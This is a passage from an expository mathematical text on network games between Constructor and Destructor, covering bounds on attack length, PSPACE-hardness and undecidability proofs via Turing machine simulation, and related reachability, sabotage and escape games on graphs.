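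The published proof doesn't rule this out. Grüner and colleagues consider whether Destructor needs the deletions to block one of Constructor's rules, but not whether he needs them to control which strength she uses to reply to another deletion. Skipping a deletion also leaves the strength in a different place than under the old strategy. Constructor may then have new replies, and the proof doesn't show that the shortened attack still works against all of them.

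One useful loop would be harmless, since the limit allows many shifts. The problem would be a chain of dependencies in which every move of the second strength requires the first to make a circuit, every move of the third requires the second to make one, and so on. If each additional strength doubled the number of circuits, an attack involving 50 strengths could take more than $2^{50}$ deletions. Sliding-block puzzles can have exponentially long shortest solutions because moving one block may require moving others out of the way many times.

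This gap leaves the proof incomplete, but it doesn't show that attacks can exceed polynomial length. The rules of the network game may prevent such chains, though this needs a separate proof. In their acknowledgements, Grüner and colleagues thank a referee for remarks that helped clarify Lemma 3.3. RWTH Aachen's *Publikationen von Frank Radmacher* lists two later works that may contain a fuller argument: the extended journal version and Radmacher's doctoral thesis, *Games on dynamic networks* (2012).

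Even without Lemma 3.3, we can show that the safety problem without weak creation is in EXPTIME. Under strict play, Constructor can create at most as many strong nodes as there were weak nodes at the start, because each creation lowers the level. The networks therefore stay polynomial in size, and there are at most exponentially many of them, so the attractor algorithm can find the winner in exponential time. The loop argument is needed to improve this bound to PSPACE.

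### Adding up the deletions

Lemma 3.4 turns the limit for each strength into a limit for the whole game. Here $|V|$ is the number of active nodes in the initial network, although $V$ elsewhere includes the deleted ones, and $|S|$ is the number of strong nodes. The lemma states that if Destructor can win, he can do so with a strict strategy that needs at most

$$|S| \cdot (2|V|-|S|)^3$$

deletions.

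At one level, each deletion except possibly the last leads to a restoration, and each restoration uses one shift of a strength. If Constructor can shift each of the $|S|$ strengths at most $n \cdot d$ times, Grüner and colleagues therefore allow $|S| \cdot n \cdot d$ deletions at that level.

They then limit the size of the network. The game starts at level $|V|-|S|$, and every strong creation lowers the level by at least one, so Constructor can create at most $|V|-|S|$ nodes. This gives

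$$n \leq |V| + (|V|-|S|) = 2|V|-|S|.$$

The number of deleted nodes $d$ is at most $n$, and there are $|V|-|S|+1$ levels, including level 0, which is at most $2|V|-|S|$. Multiplying these three limits by $|S|$ gives the bound in the lemma.

Replacing $n \cdot d$ by $n(d+1)$ doesn't change this result as long as there is a strong node, because $d+1$ is then still at most $n$. The corrected count allows fewer than $n(d+1)$ shifts for each strength, so the bound also covers the last deletion at each level, which Constructor doesn't answer with a restoration. If there are no strong nodes, Constructor can neither restore nor create anything, and Destructor makes at most one deletion at each level.

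On the cycle of six, the formula gives $2 \cdot 10^3 = 2{,}000$ deletions, although three are enough. For a network of 100 active nodes, 10 of them strong, it gives

$$10 \cdot (200-10)^3 = 68{,}590{,}000.$$

If the game is unlabelled and all the nodes start active, the number of ways to place the strong and deleted nodes is

$$\binom{100}{10} \cdot 2^{90} \approx 2 \times 10^{40}.$$

Doubling the network to 200 active nodes, with 20 strong, multiplies the bound on deletions by 16, to about 1.1 billion. The number of placements rises to about $2.5 \times 10^{81}$.

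The bound is loose even for games without creation, in which the number of nodes never changes. With 100 nodes and 10 strengths, the level falls from 90 to 1 as the number of deleted nodes rises from 0 to 89. The limits $10 \cdot 100 \cdot (d+1)$ for these levels add up to only 4,095,000 deletions.

### New strong nodes and nodes deleted at the start

The proof of Lemma 3.4 assumes that the number of strong nodes is fixed. The number is fixed when Constructor can only move strength, but the lemma also allows strong creation, and each new strong node gives her another strength to move. In the example with 10 strong and 90 weak nodes, she might eventually have up to 100 strong nodes, so multiplying by 10 at every level isn't justified.

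The number of strong nodes is still fixed within a level, because creating one lowers the level. Constructor can create at most one strong node for each weak node in the initial network, so there are never more strong nodes than there were active nodes at the start. We can therefore use the initial number of active nodes in place of $|S|$ when adding up the levels.

The lemma also omits nodes that are already deleted when the game begins. Constructor may be able to restore these, and a strength may pass through them. Suppose the initial network has 5 active nodes, one of them strong, and 95 deleted nodes. The limit $2|V|-|S|$ is then 9 nodes, but the network already has 100.

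To correct both mistakes, let $N$ be the number of all nodes in the initial network, whether active or deleted. At any level there are at most $N$ strong nodes, and creation can increase the total number of nodes to at most $2N$. If at least one node is strong, $d+1$ is also at most $2N$. Destructor can make deletions at no more than $N$ levels, since he has nothing left to delete at level 0. If the loop argument holds with the corrected limit for each strength, the number of deletions is therefore at most

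$$N \cdot N \cdot 2N \cdot 2N = 4N^4.$$

For $N=100$, this bound is 400 million. It is larger than the bound in the lemma but still polynomial, so the depth-first search runs in polynomial memory even with strong creation or nodes deleted at the start.

### Searching with little memory

The safety problem is in PSPACE for games without weak creation (Theorem 3.5). The algorithm first computes a bound $B$ on the number of deletions, such as $4N^4$. It then searches the tree of possible plays depth first and counts a branch as a win for Constructor if the network is still connected after $B$ deletions. It can stop earlier on a branch if Destructor is about to move and there is either a weak cut node or no weak node.

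The current branch contains at most $2B+1$ positions, counting the initial one and those after each player's moves. Each position takes polynomial memory, even after strong creation has added nodes and edges, so the whole branch does too.

In the unlabelled game with 100 active nodes and 10 strengths, a branch has at most 137,180,001 positions, because there are at most 68,590,000 deletions. Two bits are enough to record whether a node is strong, weak or deleted, so each network takes 200 bits. The networks on the longest branch would take about 3.4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary computer. The attractor algorithm, with one bit for each position, would need about $5 \times 10^{39}$ bytes.

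The search saves memory but not time. Even if Destructor had only two possible deletions on each turn and Constructor only one reply, the tree could have $2^{68{,}590{,}000}$ branches, a number with more than 20 million digits. The attractor algorithm would need fewer than $10^{44}$ steps for the same game, so it would be far faster on a computer with enough memory to run it.

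## How can a game carry out a Turing machine's computation?

A game can carry out a computation if one player has to simulate the next step correctly on every turn to avoid losing. In the network game, this player can be Constructor. Destructor keeps deleting weak nodes, and Constructor can replace them only with creation rules that match the machine's steps. She can keep the network connected forever if the machine runs forever, but if it halts, she eventually runs out of rules to apply and Destructor disconnects the network. This idea is used to prove that the safety problem is PSPACE-hard for games with weak creation rules, and undecidable if Constructor can also move strength and relabel nodes.

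### Tape, head and state

A Turing machine works on a tape of cells, each of which holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. Its head is at one of the cells, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. In each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol in its place, moves the head one cell to the left or right, and enters a state, which may be the same as before. The current state and the symbol under the head determine the step.

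The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that Alan Turing introduced these machines in 1936 to prove that no general procedure can decide whether a statement of first-order logic is derivable. He designed them to compute real numbers, and they had no halting state. Emil Post wanted to define which problems are solvable, so he needed machines that stop. His version halts when it reaches a state for which it has no instructions.

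A configuration of a Turing machine consists of the contents of the tape, the place of the head and the current state. It determines the rest of the computation, much as a position in a game determines how play can continue.

A machine with $r$ states and $g$ symbols has

$$r \cdot s \cdot g^s$$

possible configurations on a tape of $s$ cells. A machine that halts never repeats a configuration, so it takes fewer steps than this number, though it may still take exponentially many.

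Here is a small machine that adds 1 to a binary number written with its lowest digit on the left. It has two states, "carry" and "stop", and two instructions:

- If it is in "carry" and reads 1, it writes 0, moves right and stays in "carry".
- If it is in "carry" and reads 0, it writes 1, moves left and enters "stop".

The machine has no instructions for "stop", so it halts there. Suppose the tape has three cells containing 1, 1, 0, which represent 3, and the head starts at the left. The machine changes the first two digits to 0 and the third to 1, then halts. The tape now contains 0, 0, 1, which represents 4.

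### A network for a tape of limited length

The undecidability proof by Grüner and colleagues deals with a tape of unlimited length. If the tape has a fixed number $s$ of cells, a simplified version of their construction works, and Constructor needs only weak creation rules.

The network has one strong node for each cell. The node's label gives the cell's number and symbol, and if the head is there, also the state. In the example, the three labels at the start are

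$$(1,1,\text{carry}), \quad (2,1), \quad (3,0).$$

Two more strong nodes are labelled $\top$ and $\bot$. Every cell node has an edge to $\bot$. $\top$ and $\bot$ are connected only through two weak nodes labelled $+$, each of which has an edge to both. Destructor wins if he deletes every $+$ node, because $\top$ and $\bot$ remain active but can no longer reach each other. He can't delete any other nodes, since they are all strong.

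Each creation rule carries out one step of the machine at one place on the tape. Suppose the machine, in state $q$ and reading $a$, writes $b$, moves right and enters state $p$. For each cell number $i$ from 1 to $s-1$ and each symbol $c$ that the next cell might contain, Constructor has the rule

$$\langle (i,a,q),\ (i+1,c),\ \top,\ \bot \ \xrightarrow{\text{create}(+)}\ (i,b),\ (i+1,c,p),\ \top,\ \bot \rangle.$$

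It changes the labels of the two neighbouring cells and creates a $+$ node with edges to both cells and to $\top$ and $\bot$. A step to the left works the same way, with $i-1$ in place of $i+1$ and $i$ running from 2 to $s$. The edges from the new node to the cells make no difference, because the cells are already connected to $\bot$ and Destructor can't delete them.

If $k$ of the machine's states are not halting states, it has at most one instruction for each of the $k \cdot g$ combinations of state and symbol. Each instruction needs a rule for $s-1$ places of the head and $g$ symbols in the neighbouring cell. The number of creation rules is therefore at most

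$$k \cdot g^2 \cdot (s-1).$$

The machine that adds 1 has $k=1$, $g=2$ and $s=3$, which gives eight rules. With ten non-halting states, three symbols and 1,000 cells, there are at most 89,910 rules, but the number of configurations has 482 digits. There are far fewer rules because each depends on only two cells of the tape.

### Playing out the addition

The network for the three-cell example has seven nodes: three cells, $\top$, $\bot$ and two $+$ nodes. The table shows the network at the start of each of Destructor's turns. He deletes a $+$ node every time.

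| Turn | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Active $+$ nodes | Constructor's reply to the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, carry | 1 | 0 | 2 | Simulates the first step |
| 2 | 0 | 1, carry | 0 | 2 | Simulates the second step |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, carry | 2 | Simulates the third step |
| 4 | 0 | 0, stop | 1 | 2 | Skips, because no rule applies |
| 5 | 0 | 0, stop | 1 | 1 | None, because the network is disconnected |

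Constructor replaces the first three nodes that Destructor deletes. By then the machine has halted and only the two remaining $+$ nodes connect $\top$ to $\bot$, so Destructor wins with his fifth deletion.

A small change to the machine makes Constructor win. After the addition, the machine moves its head back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever instead of halting. It enters a state "right" in place of "stop". In "right" it moves right and enters "left", and in "left" it moves left and enters "right". Both states leave the symbol unchanged. The machine now has three non-halting states, so there are 24 creation rules. One of them applies on each of Constructor's turns, and she can replace every node that Destructor deletes.

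### Why Constructor cannot cheat

Exactly one cell's label contains a state. This label determines which instruction the machine follows and which neighbouring cell it moves to. That neighbour contains only one symbol, so at most one creation rule applies. Constructor can therefore only simulate the correct step or skip her turn.

If the machine never halts, Constructor simulates a step on every turn. At least two $+$ nodes are active at the start of each of Destructor's turns, so at least one remains after he deletes a node. She then creates another. If he skips, she can still continue the simulation, and the extra $+$ node does no harm.

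If the machine halts after $t$ steps, Constructor can create at most $t$ nodes. The network starts with two, so Destructor has at most $t+2$ nodes to delete and wins within $t+2$ deletions. Constructor can't benefit from skipping turns to save steps for later, because Destructor deletes another $+$ node each time she skips. The network has to start with two $+$ nodes because Destructor could win with his first deletion if there were only one.

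The cell numbers are essential because Constructor can choose nodes for a creation rule that aren't adjacent. Without numbers, the first step of the example could take the head from cell 1 directly to cell 3, since the rule would only require some other cell with the symbol 0. The machine would then write 1 in cell 3 and halt with 0, 1, 1 on the tape, giving 6 as the result of $3+1$. In other games, Constructor could use such jumps to keep the head away from a cell where the machine would halt.

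### From the simulation to PSPACE-hardness

For any problem in PSPACE, some deterministic machine $M$ solves it on a tape of $p(n)$ cells, where $n$ is the length of the input and $p$ is a polynomial. We change $M$ so that it halts if the answer is no and moves its head back and forth between two cells forever if the answer is yes. A spare cell at the right end gives the head room to do this.

The reduction writes the input on the first $n$ cells, leaves the others blank and builds the network and rules for $s=p(n)+1$. Constructor wins exactly when the answer is yes. The machine $M$ is the same for all inputs, so the numbers of nodes, labels and rules grow in proportion to $s$. The reduction therefore takes polynomial time, and the safety problem is PSPACE-hard for games with weak creation rules, even if Constructor has no other rules.

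All the $+$ nodes have the same function, so it doesn't matter which one Destructor deletes. The simulation therefore doesn't rely on opposed choices, as an alternating machine does. The machine can run for exponentially many steps in polynomial memory, and the game can last just as long.

A quantified Boolean formula cannot represent such a long computation step by step, because it would need separate variables for each configuration. When Mennicke proves that deciding these formulas is PSPACE-hard, he therefore halves the computation repeatedly, as in the short game for alternating machines. Let $R_i(C_1,C_2)$ be a formula that is true when the machine can get from configuration $C_1$ to $C_2$ in at most $2^i$ steps. Writing out $R_i$ separately for the two halves would at least double the length of the formula each time. With $C$ as the halfway configuration, Mennicke instead uses "for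 all" to apply a single copy to both:

$$R_{i+1}(C_1,C_2) = \exists C\,\forall (Z_1,Z_2) \in \{(C_1,C),(C,C_2)\}:\ R_i(Z_1,Z_2).$$

Each doubling now adds only about as many symbols as it takes to describe a configuration, so the formula has polynomial length. The network game doesn't need this method because Constructor can overwrite the labels of the same cells on every turn.

The simulation also shows that Destructor may need exponentially many deletions when Constructor has weak creation rules. Suppose a machine counts in binary from 0 to $2^{50}-1$ and then halts. It uses 50 cells for the digits and one at each end as a marker, so the network starts with 56 nodes. The machine takes more than a quadrillion steps, and Constructor creates a new node for each one. For a network of this size, the bound $4N^4$ would allow about 39 million deletions, but it depends on the loop argument and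 applies only to games without weak creation rules.

### Why an unlimited tape needs a different construction

Grüner and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that the safety problem is undecidable even if Constructor has only weak creation, movement and relabelling rules. Their proof simulates a machine that starts on a blank tape and can use as many cells as it needs. The game can't have a different label for every cell number, because its alphabet and rule set must be finite and nobody knows in advance how many cells the machine will use.

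Repeating the numbers 1, 2, 3 along the tape would not solve the problem. Constructor could tell left from right, but a creation rule couldn't distinguish the next cell from a cell three places further on.

Grüner and colleagues instead keep only two cells strong at a time, the head's cell and one of its neighbours. Creation rules can use only strong nodes, so Constructor can't apply them to a distant cell. The other cells are deleted but keep their labels, which store the tape's symbols. When Constructor needs one of these cells, she restores it by moving strength to it. Strength can move only between adjacent nodes, and the only other cells a cell shares edges with are its neighbours on the tape, so she can't skip cells.

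As before, every cell also has an edge to the strong node $\bot$, and only weak $+$ nodes connect $\bot$ to the strong node $\top$. A cell's label contains its symbol and shows whether it is the last cell of the tape so far. It also contains L if the cell is left of the head and R if it is right of the head. The label of the head's cell contains the machine's state and one of the marks $0$, $1$, $\triangleleft$ and $\triangleright$ in place of L or R.

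If the machine's next move is towards the other strong cell, Constructor can simulate the step at once. Leaving out the record of the last cell, the rule for a move to the right is

$$\langle (a,(q,x)),\ (c,\text{R}),\ \top,\ \bot \ \xrightarrow{\text{create}(+)}\ (b,\text{L}),\ (c,(p,0)),\ \top,\ \bot \rangle,$$

where $x$ is $0$ or $1$. The cell that the head leaves is now to its left, so its label changes to L. The other cell gets the new state $p$ and the mark $0$.

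### Moving the two strong cells

If the machine's head is about to move away from the other strong cell, Constructor first has to shift the pair of strong cells. Suppose cells 4 and 5 are strong and the head has to move from 5 to 6. The table shows her next five turns.

| Constructor's move | Strong cells afterwards | Destructor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the mark from $0$ to $\triangleright$ and creates a $+$ node | 4 and 5 | Deletes a $+$ node |
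| Moves strength from 5 to 6, which restores 6 | 4 and 6 | Deletes 5, which is now weak |
| Moves strength from 4 to 5, which restores 5 | 5 and 6 | Deletes 4, which is now weak |
| Changes the mark from $\triangleright$ to $1$ and creates a $+$ node | 5 and 6 | Deletes a $+$ node |
| Simulates the step and creates a $+$ node | 5 and 6 | Deletes a $+$ node |

The head stays at cell 5 until the last of these turns, even while that cell is deleted, because the state is part of the cell's label. Destructor deletes a $+$ node each time Constructor creates one, and deletes the cell that has become weak each time she moves strength. The number of $+$ nodes is therefore the same at the start of each of her turns.

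The marks prevent her from shifting the pair back and forth forever instead of simulating the machine. With the mark $0$, she may either start a shift or simulate a step. The marks $\triangleright$ and $\triangleleft$ allow the two movements needed for a shift to the right or left. The mark $1$ means she has used her one shift and must simulate the next step. If she has shifted the pair in the wrong direction, she can't simulate that step, and Destructor wins.

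She may also need another cell at the right end of the tape. A creation rule for $\bot$ and the head's cell adds a weak blank cell adjacent to both and marks it as the new end. Destructor deletes the new cell, but it remains part of the row, so she can later restore it by moving strength there. She can't keep adding cells without simulating the machine, because the rule works only when the head is at the end of the tape.

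### What happens if Destructor doesn't delete the weak cell

Moving strength doesn't create a $+$ node. If Destructor could delete a $+$ node after each movement, Constructor would run out of them even while simulating the machine correctly. Grüner and colleagues therefore add a relabelling rule that makes it dangerous for Destructor to leave the weak cell active.

Constructor can use this rule when three cells in a row are active, the head is at the middle one and its mark is $\triangleleft$ or $\triangleright$. The rule changes all three labels to $!$. At least one of these cells is strong, and another rule lets her use a strong $!$ node to create a $+$ node on every turn:

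$$\langle !,\ \top,\ \bot \ \xrightarrow{\text{create}(+)}\ !,\ \top,\ \bot \rangle.$$

She no longer has to simulate the machine and can replace every $+$ node that Destructor deletes. To prevent this, Destructor must delete the weak cell after each movement, which breaks up the row of three.

The same threat makes him delete a new cell at the end of the tape. If he leaves it active, the head's cell has an active neighbour on each side. Constructor can then start a shift to the right, and he has to delete the new cell before she can change the three labels to $!$.

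The published construction starts with three $+$ nodes, but this is one too few. Suppose Constructor has to shift the pair before she can simulate the next step:

1. Destructor deletes a $+$ node, which leaves two.
2. Constructor starts the shift and creates a $+$ node. He deletes one, so two are left again.
3. She moves strength to the next cell. He deletes a $+$ node instead of the weak cell, which leaves one.
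4. She changes the three active cells to $!$, but this doesn't create a $+$ node. He deletes the last one and disconnects the network.

Destructor can therefore win even if the machine never halts. Starting with four $+$ nodes corrects this mistake. One is then still active after the fourth exchange, and from her next turn on, Constructor can create another each time Destructor deletes one. If the machine halts, Destructor has one more node to delete, but this doesn't change who wins.

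With this correction, Constructor wins if the machine runs forever. She simulates its steps as long as Destructor deletes the weak cells. If he leaves three cells in a row active when the mark is $\triangleleft$ or $\triangleright$, she uses the $!$ rule.

If the machine halts, Destructor deletes the weak cell whenever there is one and otherwise deletes a $+$ node. Constructor never gets to create a $!$ label. After the machine's last step, she can make only a few more moves, such as a shift or an extension of the tape, before she has to skip every turn. Destructor then deletes the remaining $+$ nodes and wins.

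### Why no algorithm can decide the game

Destructor wins the game for a machine $M$ exactly when $M$ halts on a blank tape. An algorithm for the safety problem would therefore solve the halting problem.

No algorithm can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program $H$ could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program $K$ that takes the text of any program $P$ and uses $H$ to check whether $P$ halts on its own text. $K$ runs forever if $P$ does halt, and halts otherwise. $K$ would then halt on its own text exactly if it didn't halt on it, which is impossible.

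Starting with a blank tape doesn't make the problem easier. For any program $P$ and input $x$, we can build a machine that first writes $x$ on the tape and then runs $P$. This machine halts on a blank tape exactly when $P$ halts on $x$.

The problem remains undecidable even if we fix Constructor's rules and vary only the initial network. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other machine from a description on its tape, so we can use the rules for the universal machine and put the other machine's description in the cells of the initial network.

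The proof requires both weak creation and movement, and removing either kind of rule makes the safety problem decidable.

### Confirming that Destructor wins

A computer can still confirm every win for Destructor by a finite search. It checks whether he can disconnect the network within one move, then two, then three, and so on, counting both players' moves. Each check takes finite time because a network has only finitely many nodes that he can delete, and Constructor has only finitely many ways to apply her rules to it.

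This search finds every win because if Destructor can win at all, he can win within some fixed number of moves. Suppose it is Constructor's turn, and after each of her possible moves he can win within a certain number of further moves. She has only finitely many moves, so one of these numbers is the largest, and he can win from the current position within that number plus one. The defender in the earlier example could delay a loss for as long as she liked, but she needed infinitely many choices at a single position, which Constructor never has.

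If Constructor wins, this search never ends, but some of her wins are easy to confirm in another way. In the example where the head moves back and forth between two cells, we only need to notice that the machine has returned to an earlier configuration.

Other wins require a mathematical proof. Imagine a machine that searches for positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and an exponent $n \geq 3$ such that

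$$a^n+b^n=c^n,$$

and halts if it finds them. Constructor wins the corresponding game because Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that no such numbers exist. Simulating the machine, however long, could never establish this.

No procedure can confirm all of Constructor's wins. If one existed, we could run it alongside the search for Destructor's wins, giving each a little time in turn. Exactly one player can win, so one of the two procedures would eventually give an answer, and together they would decide the safety problem, which is impossible. A problem is semi-decidable if some procedure confirms every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no. The question of whether Destructor wins is semi-decidable in this sense, unlike the question of whether Constructor wins.

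There is also no computable limit on how many moves Destructor may need. If we could compute one from the network and the rules, we could search up to that many moves and declare Constructor the winner if Destructor had no win by then. Even small machines can run for a long time before they halt. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one with five non-halting states and two symbols that halts after 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape. If we add rules for extending the tape to the left as well as the right, Constructor can simulate this machine, and Destructor needs more than 47 million deletions to win.

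## How can a game with very simple rules still be PSPACE-hard?

A game with simple rules and short attacks can be PSPACE-hard if each player's best choices depend on what the other has already chosen. The usual way to prove hardness is to make the players set the variables of a quantified Boolean formula as they play.

The network game's simulation of long machine runs relies on weak creation rules. Without them, if the loop argument can be repaired, Destructor can win within polynomially many deletions whenever he can win at all. If each machine step takes a turn, the game can then simulate only polynomially many steps, and a deterministic machine solves only problems in P in that time. Letting only one player choose isn't enough either, because such short games are in NP. So unless NP equals PSPACE, a hardness proof for a game with short attacks has to use both players' choices.

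### Quantified Boolean formulas as games

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as $x$ or $\neg x$ ("not $x$"). A clause consists of literals joined by "or", written $\vee$, and is true if at least one of them is true. The formulas used here join their clauses by "and", written $\wedge$. In front of the clauses stands a quantifier for each variable, either $\exists$ ("there is") or $\forall$ ("for all"):

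$$Q_1x_1\,Q_2x_2 \cdots Q_mx_m\ (c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge c_n).$$

The players set the variables from left to right, and both see all earlier choices. The attacker sets the $\exists$ variables and the defender sets the $\forall$ variables. The attacker wins if every clause is true at the end, and otherwise the defender wins. The formula is true exactly when the attacker has a winning strategy.

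Take the formula

$$\exists x\,\forall y\ \big((x \vee y) \wedge (\neg x \vee \neg y)\big).$$

Its two clauses require $x$ and $y$ to have different values. The attacker has to set $x$ first, and the defender then gives $y$ the same value, so the formula is false. The formula $\forall y\,\exists x$ with the same clauses is true, because the defender sets $y$ first and the attacker can then give $x$ the opposite value.

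One satisfying assignment is enough to prove that a 3-SAT formula has a solution, but a winning strategy for the attacker has to cover every combination of the defender's choices. With 50 $\forall$ variables there are more than a quadrillion combinations, even though the players take only one turn for each variable.

The problem is still in PSPACE because depth-first search can solve it using polynomial memory. For the hardness proof, the *Network Games BibTeX-file* cites Larry Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis. The proof describes the computation of a machine with polynomial memory in a formula of polynomial length.

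Suppose the machine has $r$ states and $g$ symbols and uses $s$ cells. Its configuration takes

$$s \cdot g + s + r$$

variables: one for each symbol that each cell might contain, one for each place of the head and one for each state. The three-cell machine that adds 1 needs 11. A short formula can check whether one configuration follows from another in a single step, because each cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours in the previous configuration.

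To cover longer runs, the formula uses halfway configurations, as in the proof of Savitch's theorem. Each doubling of the number of steps adds variables for three configurations, the halfway one and the two at the ends of the half that the defender challenges. The adding machine has 48 configurations, so six doublings cover any run that halts. For a machine with 1,000 cells, three symbols and eleven states, 1,599 doublings are enough, and the formula has about 19 million variables.

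We can also limit every clause to three literals. A longer clause such as $a \vee b \vee c \vee d$ becomes

$$(a \vee b \vee h) \wedge (\neg h \vee c \vee d),$$

where $h$ is a new $\exists$ variable at the end of the list. If $a$ or $b$ is true, the attacker makes $h$ false. Otherwise he makes $h$ true, and he then needs $c$ or $d$ to be true. The new variable has to come last because he must see the other values before he sets it.

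### Generalised reachability games

In a generalised reachability game, the players move a token through a directed graph that has several target sets. The attacker wins if the token visits at least one vertex of every target set, in any order, and the defender wins if at least one set is never visited. This is a safety game if each position records which sets the token has visited, and the bad positions are those where it has visited them all. A graph with $|V|$ vertices and $n$ target sets can therefore give up to $|V| \cdot 2^n$ positions.

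*Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (Bose, Paul and colleagues, 2025) credits Nathanaël Fijalkow and Florian Horn with a direct reduction from quantified formulas to these games. For each variable $x_i$, the graph has a choice vertex $i$ with edges to two literal vertices, $x_i$ and $\neg x_i$. Both literal vertices lead to the next choice vertex, $i+1$, except those of the last variable, which lead to a final vertex with an edge to itself. The attacker moves at the choice vertices of $\exists$ variables and the defender at those of $\forall$ variables. Each clause becomes a target set containing its literals.

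On its way to the final vertex, the token passes through exactly one of the two literals of each variable. If we count the visited literals as true, every path gives a truth assignment, and the token visits a target set exactly when the corresponding clause is true. The players also choose in the same order as in the formula game, so the attacker wins exactly when the formula is true. For $m$ variables, the graph has $3m+1$ vertices and $4m+1$ edges, so a computer can build it in polynomial time.

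The formula about $x$ and $y$ gives a graph with seven vertices and two target sets, $F_1=\{x,y\}$ and $F_2=\{\neg x,\neg y\}$. The table shows every first choice and the best reply to it.

| Formula begins with | First choice | Best reply | Sets visited | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\exists x\,\forall y$ | Attacker moves to $x$ | Defender moves to $y$ | $F_1$ | Defender |
| $\exists x\,\forall y$ | Attacker moves to $\neg x$ | Defender moves to $\neg y$ | $F_2$ | Defender |
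| $\forall y\,\exists x$ | Defender moves to $y$ | Attacker moves to $\neg x$ | $F_1$ and $F_2$ | Attacker |
| $\forall y\,\exists x$ | Defender moves to $\neg y$ | Attacker moves to $x$ | $F_1$ and $F_2$ | Attacker |

Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Reachability Games*, use a longer example:

$$\forall x\,\exists y\,\forall z\,\exists u\ \big((x \vee \neg z) \wedge (y \vee \neg z) \wedge (u \vee \neg x \vee \neg y)\big).$$

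Here the defender wins by moving to $\neg x$ and later to $z$, because the token then never visits the set $\{x, \neg z\}$. If she starts with $x$ instead, the attacker can move to $y$ and later to $u$, and the token visits all three sets whatever she does at $z$.

The reduction turns true formulas into games that the attacker wins, whereas the safety problem is to decide whether the defender wins. This makes no difference for PSPACE, since a deterministic algorithm can reverse its answer.

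The problem is also in PSPACE because attacks are short. While the attacker can still win, he can force the token into a new target set within $|V|$ moves, so with $n$ sets he needs at most $n \cdot |V|$ moves. Depth-first search can explore games of that length in polynomial memory.

### How large the target sets have to be

Deciding formulas with three literals in each clause is already PSPACE-hard, so target sets of size 3 are enough for hardness. The graph in the reduction is also very simple. It looks like a chain of diamonds, and its only cycle is the loop at the final vertex.

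If every target set contains a single vertex, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the winner. Suppose the attacker can't force the token from target $t_1$ to target $t_2$ or from $t_2$ to $t_1$. The defender can then play anything until the token reaches one of these targets, and afterwards keep it away from the other. So the attacker can win only if, for every two targets, he can force the token from at least one of them to the other.

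In that case, the sets $A_i$ form a chain, each containing the one before. If the starting vertex is in the smallest set, the attacker can visit the targets in the order of the chain. The algorithm therefore only has to compute one attractor for each target and compare the attractors.

Sets of size 2 are the unsolved case when both players have choices. The reduction can't prove hardness for them, because quantified formulas with two literals in each clause can be decided in polynomial time. A clause $a \vee b$ means that if either literal is false, the other must be true, so an algorithm can follow chains of these implications. In the formula about $x$ and $y$, making $x$ true forces $y$ to be false, but the defender chooses $y$. Games with sets of size 2 might still be hard, since their graphs don't have to look like the graph of a formula.

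The complexity also depends on who has choices, as Bose and colleagues show in their 2026 paper:

| Size of the largest target set | Both players | Only the attacker | Only the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| 2 | Open | Polynomial time | NL-complete |
| 3 or more | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete | NL-complete |

If only the attacker has choices, the hardness proof uses formulas with only $\exists$ variables, and deciding whether these are true is the same problem as 3-SAT. If only the defender has choices, she needs a path that avoids one of the target sets forever, and the size of the sets doesn't matter.

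A few large sets do little harm. With $m$ edges, $n$ sets of size 1 and $k$ larger sets, the winner can be found in time proportional to

$$m \cdot n \cdot 2^k.$$

The algorithm makes a copy of the graph for each combination of larger sets that the token may already have visited and uses the chain for the single targets. This multiplies the time by about a thousand for 10 larger sets and by more than a quadrillion for 50.

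The problem becomes harder if the attacker only has to visit a given number of sets and doesn't have to choose them in advance. Suppose the defender chooses between two roads, each with two single-vertex targets. The attacker can be sure of visiting two targets, but he can't say beforehand which two. This game is PSPACE-complete even for sets of size 2. For sets of size 1, it is at least as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. If the attacker must name his targets before play begins, the single-vertex case can again be solved in polynomial time, because he only needs to find the longest chain of attractors that all contain the starting vertex.

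### The sabotage game

A generalised reachability game has a fixed graph and a record of which sets have been visited. In the sabotage game, the changing graph replaces this record. Traveller attacks, and Demon defends by cutting edges. A position consists of Traveller's vertex and the set of remaining edges, so a small graph can have exponentially many positions.

Christof Löding and Philipp Rohde showed in *Solving the Sabotage Game is PSPACE-hard* (2003) that this is enough to make the game PSPACE-hard. According to the abstracts in the *Network Games BibTeX-file*, they proved hardness for multigraphs, in which several edges may join the same two vertices. Each cut removes only one of these edges. The problem is also in PSPACE because the game is short.

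The game is also PSPACE-hard if Traveller has to visit every vertex exactly once, or at least once, instead of reaching a single destination. It remains hard if Demon removes several edges in each round or removes vertices instead of edges.

Löding and Rohde also studied a logic whose formulas can describe what is true after deleting an edge. Deciding whether such a formula holds in a given graph is PSPACE-complete. The formulas can alternate between "for every deletion" and "there is a move", much like the quantifiers in a quantified Boolean formula.

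### The escape game Nemesis

*Nemesis, an Escape Game in Graphs* (Bergé, Dailly and Gerard, 2026) shows in detail how deletions can act as quantifiers. Some vertices of an undirected graph are exits. In each round, the fugitive moves along an edge, and his opponent, the Nemesis, then permanently deletes one edge anywhere in the graph. The fugitive wins if he reaches an exit. The Nemesis, who is the defender, wins if no path to an exit remains.

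If the fugitive reaches a vertex with edges to two exits, he wins, because the Nemesis can delete only one of those edges before his next move. If the vertex has only one exit edge, she deletes it and he has to find another way out.

On a multigraph, we can merge all the exits into one vertex and keep the parallel edges, which turns the game into the sabotage game on an undirected multigraph, with the fugitive as Traveller. Bergé and colleagues prove hardness first for multigraphs and then for simple graphs, which have no parallel edges.

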